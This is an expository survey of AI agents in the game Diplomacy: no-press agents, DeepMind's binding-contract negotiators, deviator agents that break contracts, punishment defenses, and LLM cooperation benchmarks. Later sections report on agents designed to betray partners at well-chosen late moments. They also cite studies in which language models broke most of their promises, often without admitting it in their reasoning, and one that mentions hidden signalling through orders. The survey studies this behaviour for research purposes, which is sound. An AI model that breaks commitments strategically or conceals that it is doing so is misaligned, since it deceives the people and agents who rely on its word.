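SearchBot had already done well against people. In 116 anonymous games on webDiplomacy it averaged 26.6 percent, and it ranked 17th of the site's 901 no-press players. Gray and colleagues also invited the top two finishers of the 2017 world championship to play against six copies of it. The two players averaged 5.7 percent over 35 games, compared with 39.1 percent against six DipNets. They evidently couldn't exploit SearchBot easily, but that may not mean SearchBot played better than they did. The DORA results suggest that a lone outsider among six identical programs may do badly because it doesn't know their conventions.

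In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) entered DORA and three other agents in a tournament with 62 human participants. Two of the three were versions of a new agent, Diplodocus, which was trained much like DORA but penalized for straying too far from human play. The third, BRBot, had learned an approximate best response to a network that imitated people. Each of the 200 games had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was.

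| Agent | Average score over 50 games | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 |

Diplodocus-High ranked first of the 43 participants who played at least five games, and DORA ranked 32nd. The margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best human players, or even clearly better than BRBot. The results do support the conclusion that Diplodocus played at expert level, and that DORA, which had beaten leading players one-on-one, was about average among human players in the full game.

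DORA probably had other problems besides unfamiliar conventions. Three human experts reviewed games without knowing which agent was which, and all criticized DORA's general play. One found that it made easily avoidable blunders even when working alone. Another thought it misjudged how people would react, for instance by failing to allow for a player's desire for revenge.

The experts disagreed about how well the better agents cooperated. One rated Diplodocus-High's ability to cooperate as low, another called it good, and the third saw very strong cooperation in one game and self-defeating fights in others. Each expert reviewed different games, which may partly explain the disagreement. Cooperation is also hard to judge from orders alone, because a failed support could be a clumsy offer of help, a deliberate signal or a mistake.

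One expert said BRBot's friendly moves lost their meaning as signals because it made them toward every other power. It was also ready to attack whenever it saw a chance, so its offers could look deceitful.

### Silence as a control condition

No-press Diplomacy works best as one half of a comparison, in which the same agents play the same opponents with and without messages. Later researchers used it this way. DeepMind built its 2022 negotiators on no-press agents, and others tested language models with messages turned off. Mukobi and colleagues instead used a no-press agent as an aggressor in Welfare Diplomacy.

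The difference between the two scores can reflect coordination as well as persuasion. Messages as simple as "I will attack from Marseilles" might greatly help two agents with incompatible habits but do nothing for two that already share a convention. A third condition, in which players may only announce their own next orders, would help separate this kind of coordination from bargaining.

A no-press score by itself is even harder to interpret. It reflects tactics, prediction, skill at reading signals, familiarity with the other players' conventions, and a good deal of luck. Goff remarked that without talk, chance largely determines who gets attacked early, whereas a player who can talk has much more control over this. The two-player version comes closer to measuring tactics and prediction alone, but only because it has no potential partners. For the seven-player game, researchers can at least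 report results against several kinds of opponents, since DORA would look superb or mediocre depending on which ones they chose.

The variant removes most of the ways a Diplomacy player can be trustworthy or treacherous. A silent player that supports a neighbor one year and attacks it the next has not broken its word, because its support was not a definite promise. It also cannot offer help in the spring in return for a particular favor in the fall. Success without these options may not carry over to the full game. The expert who rated Diplodocus-High's cooperation as low compared it to many excellent no-press players who fight on when attacked, and predicted that this style would fail once players could talk.

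All these agents were specialized networks that predate today's language models, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. Hidden communication is still a problem, however, because a language model can signal through its orders even when its messages are switched off. *DipLLM* (2025), which fine-tunes a language model to play Diplomacy, also describes no-press players as conveying their intentions this way.

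## Binding contracts at DeepMind, 2022

Negotiators in the Diplomacy league rarely did better than the same tactical module playing without negotiating. In December 2022, Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind reported much better results from a similar design. They took agents that Anthony and colleagues had trained for no-press Diplomacy, gave them a simple way to make binding contracts about their next orders, and had them play against copies that could not make contracts. The agents with contracts won up to two and a half times as often.

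The contracts left the board, orders and scoring unchanged. In Anthony and colleagues' games, a win is worth 1 point, and if nobody has won after about 80 game years, the survivors share the point equally. The players' scores still add up to 1, so a contract that improves two players' chances must worsen somebody else's.

The contracts were binding because the agents were programmed never to give an order that broke one. The game would still have accepted such an order, so the researchers could later swap in agents that break contracts without changing anything else. In the league, by contrast, the software framework ruled out broken deals, according to *Agent Madoff* (2019), an account of one of the entries.

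### An earlier game with contracts

DeepMind researchers had already tried contracts in a much smaller game called Gifting (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020, *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*). Three players start with five chips each. On each turn, a player must either give one of their starting chips to another player or discard it. The player with the most chips at the end wins one point, and players who tie for the most split it.

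If everyone discards everything, all three tie and get a third of a point each. Two players who give each other all their chips get half a point each, and the third gets nothing. But giving away a chip only helps the recipient, so a player who has just received one does better to discard the next chip than to give one in return.

Hughes and colleagues call this an alliance dilemma. The game is zero-sum among the three players, but any two of them could do better by trusting each other, and each has a reason not to. Programs that learned the game by trial and error soon discarded all their chips.

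The researchers then let each player offer a contract that named a partner and an action for each of them. If two players offered each other the same contract, the software forced both to comply. Two players who could sign contracts consistently shared the win against a third who could not. When all three could sign contracts, they competed for a partner, since only two can profit from an alliance.

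### What a contract restricts

For Diplomacy, Kramár and colleagues define a contract between players $i$ and $j$ as a pair

$$D = (R_i, R_j)$$

where $R_i$ contains the sets of orders that player $i$ may still give next turn, out of all its legal ones, and $R_j$ does the same for player $j$. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, give an example with two players, Red and Green. Red may not move from the Ruhr to Burgundy and must move from Piedmont to Marseilles, while Green must move from Brest to Gascony. Both can order their other units as they like. The contract lapses after one turn.

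Each agent has a policy network, which gives a probability for every set of orders a player might choose, and a value network, which estimates every player's chance of winning from a given position. To respect a contract, the agent sets the probability of each forbidden set of orders to zero and scales up the rest so that they again add up to 1:

$$\pi_i^{R_i}(s,a) = \frac{\pi_i(s,a)}{\sum_{a' \in R_i} \pi_i(s,a')} \quad \text{for } a \in R_i$$

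Here $\pi_i(s,a)$ is the original probability that player $i$ chooses orders $a$ in position $s$.

Suppose the network assigns probability 0.5 to Germany attacking Burgundy, 0.3 to Germany holding and 0.2 to Germany attacking Belgium. If Germany makes a contract with France to stay out of Burgundy, the probabilities become 0, 0.6 and 0.4. France can make the same calculation, so the contract protects Burgundy and helps France predict what Germany will do.

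### Two ways to reach an agreement

Kramár and colleagues tested two protocols, or sets of rules for making contracts. Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, each pair of players has only one possible contract, and the players merely decide whether they want it:

1. Each agent decides, for each of the other six, whether to offer the contract.
2. The contract takes effect between any two agents that both offered it.
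3. The agents choose their orders. An agent with several contracts must obey all of them.

The contract in these experiments was Peace. A player at peace with France may not move into a province that a French unit occupies, enter or stay in a supply center that France owns, or help any other unit do so. All the agents share this exact definition, so they avoid the misunderstandings that DAIDE's vague "peace" made possible. But Peace only forbids attacks, so it wouldn't commit England to supporting a French attack on Burgundy.

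The Propose-Choose protocol does allow such requests, because a contract specifies the orders of every unit that the two players have:

1. Each agent may propose one contract to each of the other six.
2. Each agent looks at all the contracts it has proposed or received, up to 12 in total, and chooses one.
3. A contract takes effect only if both of its parties chose it.

France could propose a contract in which its army in Marseilles attacks Burgundy with support from the English army in Belgium. The contract would also include orders for all the other French and English units. If both players choose it, their orders are sure to match, so they don't need the shared habits that no-press players depend on.

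Two agents might easily fail to agree because they choose different contracts, for instance if each picks its own proposal. The researchers therefore let an agent indicate that it would accept either its own proposal or its partner's. If both agents accept both contracts but rank them differently, the protocol picks one at random.

An agent can be at peace with all six others under Mutual Proposal, but it can have only one contract per turn under Propose-Choose. Each contract is between two players, so at least one of the seven must go without. England will therefore probably turn down a proposal that gives it almost nothing if Germany offers a better one, so a proposer has to consider what its partner would gain.

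### Deciding whether to offer peace

For the Mutual Proposal protocol, the agents use a method called Restriction Simulation Sampling. Suppose France is considering peace with Germany:

1. France simulates the next turn many times, drawing orders for all seven powers from the policy network. The value network estimates France's chance of winning from each resulting position, and France takes the average.
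2. It goes through the same simulated turns again, but redraws any French or German orders that would break the peace.
3. It offers peace if its average chance of winning is higher in the second set.

If France's chance of winning is 0.15 without the contract and 0.17 with it, France makes the offer. Reusing the simulated orders reduces the effect of luck, because the two averages differ only where the contract forced a change in orders. Germany does the same calculation for its own chances. France doesn't have to predict Germany's answer, since an offer that Germany doesn't return has no effect.

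The method assumes that no other players reach an agreement. This can mislead an agent, because peace with Germany may be worth less to France if Germany also makes peace with everyone else.

### Finding a joint plan

Propose-Choose requires a search, because two powers have far too many combinations of orders to examine them all. Kramár and colleagues call their method Mutually Beneficial Deal Sampling. To prepare a proposal for England, France does the following:

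1. It draws many plausible sets of orders for itself and for England from the policy network. It keeps the most promising ones, judged mainly by the proposer's chance of winning but partly by the partner's.
2. It combines each remaining French set with each English set. Ten of each would give 100 possible contracts.
3. It estimates both powers' chances of winning under each contract, using simulated orders for the other five powers.
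4. It estimates the same two chances without a contract, assuming that each power plays the best orders it can find alone.
5. It compares the contracts by how much each power gains from them.

France must then weigh its own gain against England's. The agents do this with the Nash bargaining solution, which comes from game theory. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two players' results under a deal, and $d_1^0$ and $d_2^0$ are their results without one, the solution is the deal with the highest value of

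$$(d_1 - d_1^0)^+ \times (d_2 - d_2^0)^+$$

The plus signs mean that a loss counts as zero, so a deal that harms either party scores nothing.

Suppose France and England each have a 0.14 chance of winning without a deal. A deal that raises France's chance to 0.20 and England's to 0.16 scores 0.06 × 0.02 = 0.0012. A deal that gives each of them 0.18 scores 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, so the agents prefer it. A third deal, giving France 0.22 and England 0.15, has the highest combined chance but scores only 0.0008, because England gains only 0.01.

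Multiplying the gains has several advantages. The agents never pick a deal if they have found another that is better for both parties. The choice of units doesn't affect the ranking, because expressing France's chances in percent would multiply every score by 100. And if the available deals treat the two players symmetrically, both have the same chance of winning. Kramár and colleagues wanted balanced deals partly because a partner is more likely to accept them.

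### Offers from other players

The example assumes that France and England must each manage alone if they can't agree. But France might make a deal with Italy instead, and then the value of not agreeing with England is whatever France could get from Italy. Negotiators call this fallback the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA.

If a deal with Italy would give France a 0.17 chance of winning, only the part above 0.17 counts as France's gain from an English deal. Nothing has changed for England:

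| France's chance under the deal | England's chance | Score if France has no other offer | Score if Italy offers France 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.0016 | 0.0004 |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.0012 | 0.0006 |
| 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.0008 | 0.0005 |

The deal that favors France now scores highest. France gets better terms from England because it has another potential partner, much as a job applicant with a second offer can ask for a higher salary.

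Italy's willingness to deal with France depends in turn on Italy's own alternatives, so the agents must estimate all these values together. They start from the values without any deals and then simulate rounds of bargaining. In each round, every pair provisionally picks its highest-scoring deal, and every player looks for the best deal it could get from somebody else. The agents use these results to update the no-deal values for the next round. They move each value only part of the way toward its new estimate, because the simulated players might otherwise keep switching back and forth between partners.

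France uses the final values to pick its best proposal for each player. Once all players have made their proposals, it scores them with the same values. Among the partners with whom it has a mutually beneficial deal, it prefers the one whose highest-scoring deal is best for France.

### Negotiators against silent agents

Kramár and colleagues filled one to six of the seven seats with communicating agents and the rest with silent ones, and measured win rates over 10,000 games for each setting. All the agents used the same networks. When no contract applied, they all chose orders by sampled best response, the one-turn search from no-press Diplomacy.

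| Protocol | What a contract covers | Contracts per agent each turn | Largest advantage over silent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual Proposal | Peace | Up to 6 | 1.56 times as many wins |
| Propose-Choose | All orders of both powers | At most 1 | 2.49 times as many wins |

A lone communicator has nobody to make a contract with, so it chooses its orders as the silent agents do and should win as often as they do. This makes it a useful control, because any clear difference in win rate must come from something other than contracts. The communicators' advantage over silent agents grew with their number of potential partners. Luck can't explain advantages this large, since the standard error of one player's win rate over 10,000 games is about 0.35 percentage points.

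Because the advantage grew in this way, the largest ratios should come from games with six communicators and one silent agent. Ignoring draws, a ratio of 2.49 would mean that each communicator won about 15.6 percent of games and the silent agent 6.3 percent. Equal players would each win 14.3 percent, so each communicator would have gained about 1.3 percentage points and the silent agent would have lost 8. If the silent agent could also have made contracts, all seven would have won 14.3 percent each.

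The experiment therefore shows that contracts give players who can make them an advantage over those who can't. It can't show whether contracts make a whole group better off, because testing that requires a general-sum game. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, in which language models trade colored chips to cross a board. The two players' combined score averaged 77 percent of the maximum without contracts and 89 percent with contracts that the software enforced. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of getting language models to cooperate in simple general-sum games. The two most effective were binding agreements to pay each other for particular actions and letting a trusted mediator choose the players' moves.

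### What the advantage can be attributed to

Silent and communicating agents used the same tactics, so the difference in their win rates reflects the value of finding and agreeing on joint plans. As with messages in general, part of this value may come from knowing a partner's orders in advance rather than from bargaining.

It is harder to say why Propose-Choose gave a larger advantage than Mutual Proposal. The most likely reason seems to be that Propose-Choose contracts can arrange support as well as prevent attacks, but the protocols also differ in the number of contracts per agent and in how agents choose them. Kramár and colleagues note that Mutual Proposal might do better with a contract other than Peace. Offering Peace contracts under Propose-Choose could test whether the type of contract explains the difference.

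The results also help explain the failures in the Diplomacy league. The league's organizers thought the entries needed to plan for future turns, but DeepMind's contracts were very valuable despite never extending beyond the next turn. One likely reason is that DeepMind's agents judged a deal by each player's chance of winning the whole game. England may capture nothing by helping France take Burgundy, but it still benefits if this weakens Germany. A negotiator that counts only the centers it will gain this turn would reject the deal.

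This is some evidence that the league's problem was the submitted negotiators rather than binding deals themselves. It doesn't show whether D-Brane could have made good use of better deals, because DeepMind's agents had much stronger tactics.

### Agents that know each other's minds

These agents can predict one another unusually easily. France estimates what a contract is worth to England with the same value network England uses, and predicts the other players' orders with the network from which they draw their own candidate orders. France can therefore predict very well which deals England will favor, and England can't gain by understating its interest.

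Human negotiators have to work out what the other side wants, which the other side often has reasons to hide. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) treats bargaining with all private information revealed as an upper limit on what honest negotiators can achieve. DeepMind's result is similarly close to a best case. The agents might do much worse with partners that play differently, as DORA did among strangers in no-press Diplomacy. One could test this by giving each negotiator networks from a separate training run and measuring how much of the advantage remains.

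As in the league, agents in these games cannot persuade each other. An agent can only propose a contract, which its partner evaluates by simulation.

### Larger and longer deals

All the contracts were between two players. If France needs help from both England and Italy to defeat Germany, under Propose-Choose it can still make a contract with only one of them each turn, so it has to guess the other's orders. Allowing contracts among three or more players would make the search much harder, since the number of possible alliances grows very quickly with the number of players.

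The agents also couldn't trade support in the spring for support in the fall, because each contract had to look worthwhile to both parties on the turn they made it.

Hughes and colleagues tried longer contracts in Gifting. A player had to carry out a promised action within six time steps or lose a point. At first, players that were still acting at random often broke their contracts, so they learned not to sign any. The researchers had to force them to make some random offers during training before they learned that keeping a contract could benefit them. The players eventually formed alliances, but they gave away fewer chips than players who could not break their contracts.

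Longer contracts also have to handle unpredictable events. Sajja and Zimmermann had language models negotiate a catering contract that covered several weeks of payments and deliveries. The models made good contracts when conditions were stable, but in one setting with highly uncertain supplies, only three of nine pairs agreed on contracts that benefited both sides. The models added clauses about what to do if something went wrong only when the researchers prompted them. A Diplomacy contract for the whole of 1903 would need many such clauses to cover questions such as whether England still owes France support if Russia lands an army in Scotland.

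### The researchers' own list of limits

Kramár and colleagues started with agents trained to play without communicating and added negotiation afterward. The networks were not trained further, so the agents never learned to move their units in ways that would make them better partners or strengthen their bargaining position. The researchers suggest that training both skills together might produce stronger agents.

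The method also needs an exact, predictable model of the game because it simulates what each contract would lead to. Diplomacy provides such a model, but most real negotiations don't. The paper lists the simple protocols as another limitation and leaves open how agents might share knowledge or goals, make agreements among more than two players, or cope with hidden information. After the initial imitation stage, nothing in the agents' training kept their play close to human play, so success against copies is weak evidence of how well they would work with people.

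The largest omission in DeepMind's negotiators is trust. They always treat the chance that a partner will honor an agreement as 100 percent, which is safe only as long as every partner obeys its contracts. *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions* (Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) accounts for trust in full-press games by multiplying an agreement's value to a player by that player's estimate of the chance that the other side will honor it. For example, an agreement worth 0.06 to France scores 0.03 if France estimates a 50 percent chance that England will keep it.

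## Broken contracts and punishment

DeepMind's negotiators kept every contract and assumed that their partners would too. Kramár and colleagues then added deviators, agents that may accept a contract and then give orders that violate it. The deviators easily beat the agents that kept their word. The researchers next let the other players respond to broken contracts. A deviator tuned to play against retaliating opponents kept almost all its contracts.

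### Two kinds of deviator

Deviators use the same networks as the honest negotiators and negotiate the same way. They differ only in how they choose orders after making a contract, so any difference in win rates must come from the freedom to break it.

The Simple Deviator chooses its orders as if it had no contracts. Suppose Germany has promised France to stay out of Burgundy. Germany predicts France's orders as if France had promised nothing either, and picks the best orders it can find, which may happen to keep its own promise.

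The Conditional Deviator uses the contract to predict what its partner will do:

1. Germany simulates the next turn many times, assuming that France will obey the contract.
2. It finds its best orders overall, and its best orders among those that keep all its contracts.
3. It breaks the contract if doing so gives it a higher estimated chance of winning.

For example, France may have moved the army guarding Burgundy to Spain, giving Germany a 0.19 chance of winning if it attacks and 0.16 if it keeps its promise. Germany ignores how France will treat it afterward, so any gain, however small, is enough to make it attack. Under the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract lists the orders of every French unit, so Germany knows exactly where France will be weak.

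Kramár and colleagues filled one to six seats with deviators and the rest with honest negotiators, and ran 10,000 games for each combination. Simple Deviators won significantly more often than the honest negotiators, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often. Ignoring draws, a single deviator that won three times as often as each of six honest players would win a third of all games, and each honest player would win a ninth.

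The Simple Deviator did well even though it didn't use the contract's information about its partner's plans. The partner still had to stay out of the Deviator's territory or support its attacks, while the Deviator could make any move it liked.

### Refusing deals and retaliating

The researchers tested two defenses. Agents with either defense never break contracts. They play like honest negotiators until another player breaks a contract with them, then treat that player differently for the rest of the game.

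A Binary Negotiator makes no more contracts with the violator. A Sanctioning Agent also chooses orders that hurt the violator. Player $i$ normally ranks its possible orders by $V_i$, its own estimated chance of winning after the turn. Once player $j$ has broken a contract with it, a Sanctioning Agent ranks them by

$$V_i - \alpha V_j$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much it cares about lowering the violator's chance. At $\alpha = 0$ it doesn't retaliate at all, and at a very high $\alpha$ it cares only about making the violator lose. Kramár and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$. If several players have broken contracts with the agent, it subtracts all their chances.

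Suppose Germany has betrayed France, and France is choosing between two sets of orders:

| France's orders | France's chance | Germany's chance | Score with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture Spain | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Attack Munich | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

An honest negotiator would capture Spain, but a Sanctioning Agent attacks Munich. It accepts a 0.03 drop in its own chance of winning to lower Germany's by 0.15. It would make the same choice at any $\alpha$ above 0.2.

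Both defenses worked, but how well they worked depended on how many players used them. Binary Negotiators greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage and sometimes won more often than the deviators, though deviators could still win more often when there were few Binary Negotiators. Sanctioning Agents did better. When they held at least four of the seven seats, and so outnumbered the deviators, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent.

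The number of Sanctioning Agents probably matters because each one retaliates only when another player breaks a contract with it. A Conditional Deviator playing against six Sanctioning Agents can soon face retaliation from all six, while one playing against five other deviators and a single Sanctioning Agent can face it only from that agent.

Neither defense costs anything as long as everyone keeps their contracts, since the agents then play exactly like honest negotiators.

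### Who benefits from punishment

When France attacks Munich in the example, France and Germany together lose 0.18. The seven players' chances always add up to 1, so the other five gain 0.18 between them. For $\alpha = 1$, the Sanctioning Agent's score can be rewritten to show this:

$$V_i - V_j = 2V_i + V_{\text{others}} - 1$$

where $V_{\text{others}}$ is the combined chance of the five players who are neither the punisher nor the violator. Punishing Germany is therefore the same as caring about the five bystanders half as much as about oneself.

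When France punishes a player for breaking a contract, England can benefit without moving a unit, so it has reason to leave the punishing to France. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) describe punishment by peers as a form of altruism that requires sacrifice, and warn that sustained punishment may harm the punisher. They propose a method that balances the effect of punishment against the harm to the punisher.

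The formula also implies that players cannot credibly threaten punishment when only two of them can still win. If those two are France and Germany, $V_{\text{others}}$ is zero and the score becomes $2V_i - 1$, which ranks France's orders exactly as $V_i$ does. France was already doing all it could to stop Germany, so it cannot punish a betrayal by trying harder.

### Waiting for the right moment

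Conditional Deviators provoke retaliation early because they break contracts for the slightest gain. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a Learned Deviator, which waits for a better opportunity. It keeps all its contracts until a turn on which two conditions hold:

- The immediate gain from breaking its contracts, $\phi$, is above a threshold. In the Burgundy example, $\phi$ is 0.19 − 0.16 = 0.03.
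- The other players' ability to make it regret the betrayal, $\psi$, is below another threshold.

From then on it plays as a Conditional Deviator.

The researchers estimate $\psi$ from the players' chances of winning after the betrayal:

$$\psi = \min(V_p,\; 1 - V_d - V_p)$$

Here $V_d$ is the deviator's chance and $V_p$ is that of the strongest player with whom it has a contract. Some invented positions, with Germany as the deviator and France as its strongest partner, show how this works:

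| Position | Germany | France | Other five | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's partners are weak | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Two-player race | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Open game | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Germany would risk little by betraying a weak partner, or by betraying France in a two-player race, where France is already trying to stop it. Betrayal would be much riskier in the open game, where France is strong enough to do damage and has other things it could do besides oppose Germany.

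The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds, playing one Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents in over 40,000 games for each. The best combinations gave these results:

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Wins compared with a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% more | 1.0% more |
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
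| Share of those games that the deviator won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Winning 1.7 percent more often means winning about 14.5 percent of games when each opponent wins about 14.3 percent. This advantage could be luck, because with 40,000 games the 1.7 percent has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, and choosing the best of many combinations favors lucky ones.

But a better-designed traitor might gain more. The Learned Deviator considers only two features of a position, and because it negotiates like an honest agent, it never proposes a contract to set up a betrayal. A human player might offer Germany a treaty so that Germany will leave its border undefended.

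The deviator wins 53 percent of games after a betrayal, but this doesn't show that betrayal helps it win. The deviator tends to wait until its partners are weak, so it might have won many of those games anyway. One could measure the effect of betrayal by replaying the same positions with the contracts kept.

Kramár and colleagues note that human players sometimes follow the same strategy, keeping their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game. They suggest that Diplomacy's design rewards this by letting players gain from betraying opponents who would struggle to respond.

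### What a record of kept promises can hide

The Learned Deviator keeps 99.8 percent of its contracts, breaking one in 500, but that figure alone doesn't show that it is trustworthy. The agent is ready to break its contracts from the first turn, and it keeps most of them only because it seldom sees a suitable opportunity to break one. A player that keeps 99 minor contracts and breaks the one that decides the game would have a 99 percent record.

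An evaluator would learn more by looking only at promises the agent could have gained from breaking. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted such opportunities for nine language models in six simple games in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*. They assigned every player a public promise, showed the model what the others had promised, and let it choose its action privately. The payoffs were known exactly, so they could list every case where the model would gain by breaking its promise.

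The models broke 56.6 percent of their promises overall. In games with only two actions, they took more than 70 percent of their opportunities to profit by breaking a promise. Most of the models usually didn't acknowledge in their written reasoning that they were breaking one.

These figures don't show how often the models would betray a partner in Diplomacy. The models had not chosen their promises, each game lasted one round, and nobody could punish them. Some of the broken promises also left the group no worse off.

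In Diplomacy, an evaluator could pick out the turns on which $\phi$ is high and $\psi$ is low, and report the percentage of contracts the agent kept on those turns. The Learned Deviator would score very low if the evaluator used the Deviator's own thresholds for $\phi$ and $\psi$, because it breaks its contracts when those thresholds are crossed.

"Honesty" in this research means keeping contracts, and does not cover whether statements are true. The protocols only let agents propose and choose contracts, so they can't lie about an offer from Italy or about why they are building fleets. A player in full press could keep every promise and still mislead all the other players.

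Broken contracts are also unusually easy to detect in these games, because each contract specifies exactly which orders it allows and all players see the orders afterward. In full press, England and France may honestly disagree about whether England broke a vague promise to "help in the south". If France then retaliated for the rest of the game, a misunderstanding would become a lasting feud. DipBlue's trust ratio, which can recover when a neighbor behaves peacefully, might work better in full press.

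### Why the punishers might stop

Sanctioning Agents retaliate because Kramár and colleagues programmed them to. The researchers also examined what might happen if the agents could learn to behave differently. They found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is close to an equilibrium but not at one, so its members still have some incentive to change.

Sanctioning Agents might start breaking contracts themselves, since the Learned Deviator's results suggest that an occasional late betrayal can benefit the betrayer. They might also stop punishing, because punishing lowers their own chances of winning. Kramár and colleagues note that punishing others hurts an agent more when many players break their contracts, which is also when the group needs punishment most.

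A population that never breaks contracts could gradually lose its willingness to punish. If nobody needs punishing, players who are willing to punish do no better than those who aren't, so selecting players by their results would not preserve that willingness. A player who joined later and broke contracts would then face less retaliation.

After a betrayal, an agent that chooses freely must also decide whether revenge is worth the losses it would bring. The language models that Mukobi and colleagues tested in Welfare Diplomacy often failed to punish aggressors.

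Kramár and colleagues contrast this with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a simple game that the same two players repeat. Cooperation in that game can be fully stable because a player who cheats in one round can suffer for it in the next. In Diplomacy, a player who betrays everyone on turn 93 and wins on turn 110 never faces the consequences.

Bachrach and Kramár therefore suggest having the same opponents play many games of Diplomacy, or tracking players' reputations. They also mention courts, which make people who break contracts compensate the other parties.

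### CoopEval's comparison of remedies

Nobody appears to have tested these remedies in Diplomacy with DeepMind's agents, but Tewolde and colleagues compared similar ones in much simpler games. In CoopEval, they told each of six language models to maximize its own points. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning.

The models played four social dilemmas, games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off than cooperation would:

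- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Naming a slightly lower price than the other seller pays, so rational sellers end up at 2.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.
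- In the public goods game, three players can each contribute to a fund that grows by half and is then split equally, including among those who gave nothing.

Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms to each game.

**Repetition.** The same players meet again with 80 percent probability after each round, and can see what happened in the last three rounds.

With reputation, players get new partners each round and see those partners' records. One version shows only a partner's own recent games, and an extended version also shows the records of that partner's past partners.

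**Mediation.** Players can let a mediator move for them. They know its plan in advance. For example, it might cooperate if both players use it and defect if only one does.

Contracts set payments for particular actions and take effect only if every player accepts them. The models proposed and voted on their own designs for both contracts and mediation.

These contracts work differently from DeepMind's. They don't forbid any action, but make some actions more expensive. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who defects must pay the other player 2 points:

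| Your choice | Other player's choice | Your points without the contract | Your points with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 2 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |

With the contract, you always get one point more by cooperating than by defecting, instead of one point less. You therefore have to trust whoever collects the payments rather than the other player.

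### Scores under each mechanism

Every model played with every other, making more than 50,000 decisions in all. Tewolde and colleagues put the four games on a common scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates. They also simulated a population in which models with higher scores become more common over 1,000 steps:

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
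|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, extended | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except the oldest, GPT-4o, almost always defected. Selection reduced cooperation slightly further by removing GPT-4o, which sometimes cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection increased cooperation because the models that used the mechanism well also earned the most.

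Results varied widely between games, which the averages don't show. Repetition achieved 89 percent of the possible gain in the trust game and 77 percent in the prisoner's dilemma, but only 36 percent in the traveler's dilemma and 33 percent in the public goods game. Contracts were more consistent, at 71 to 88 percent. With such variation across only four games, it isn't clear that mediation is better than repetition.

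Reputation was surprisingly ineffective. Models punished defection, defecting 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

In a later article, *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the models may have found the histories hard to interpret and that they had no way to agree on a common standard for judging them. He also cautions that the scores apply to these particular versions of the mechanisms. A reputation system that simply labeled each player as trustworthy or not might do much better.

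### What simple games can tell us about Diplomacy

CoopEval's games are general-sum, so they can show whether a mechanism makes the whole group better off, which DeepMind's experiments could not. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if some outcome is better for every player than a Nash equilibrium of the original game, the mechanisms can make that outcome stable, and players would have good reason to carry out their threats if somebody cheated. Repetition and extended reputation also require a high enough chance of another round. This theorem, CoopEval's main theoretical result, doesn't apply to Standard Diplomacy, because no outcome of that game is better for all seven players than another.

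Contracts would also be harder to use in Diplomacy. Points in CoopEval are easy to transfer, but a Diplomacy player can't hand over 2 percent of its chance of winning. It could give up a supply center as compensation, but the center might be worth much more to one player than to another. Something outside the game would also have to enforce the transfer.

Talk is more useful in Diplomacy than in a social dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues don't count nonbinding talk as a cooperation mechanism, because defecting in a social dilemma is the best move whatever the players say beforehand. In Diplomacy, talk can help France and England coordinate their orders even if neither could punish the other for lying.

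The simple games also make it much easier to spot when a betrayal would help a player. CoopEval's models can read the payoffs in their instructions, whereas a Diplomacy player has to work out whether attacking an ally now will help it win 20 turns later.

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues had language models negotiate and carry out catering contracts, which lie between these extremes. The models broke their contracts with cooperative partners in 16 to 90 percent of games, and did so consistently even when the contracts became easier to keep. Telling the models not to break contracts, or describing institutional incentives for keeping them, reduced the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, but the models then earned considerably less.

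One of the reference strategies in that study keeps a contract until its partner breaks it, then does whatever is best for itself against a partner that exploits others. It protects itself but, unlike a Sanctioning Agent, sacrifices nothing to hurt the violator. Testing it in Diplomacy would show how much of the Sanctioning Agents' success depends on making that sacrifice.

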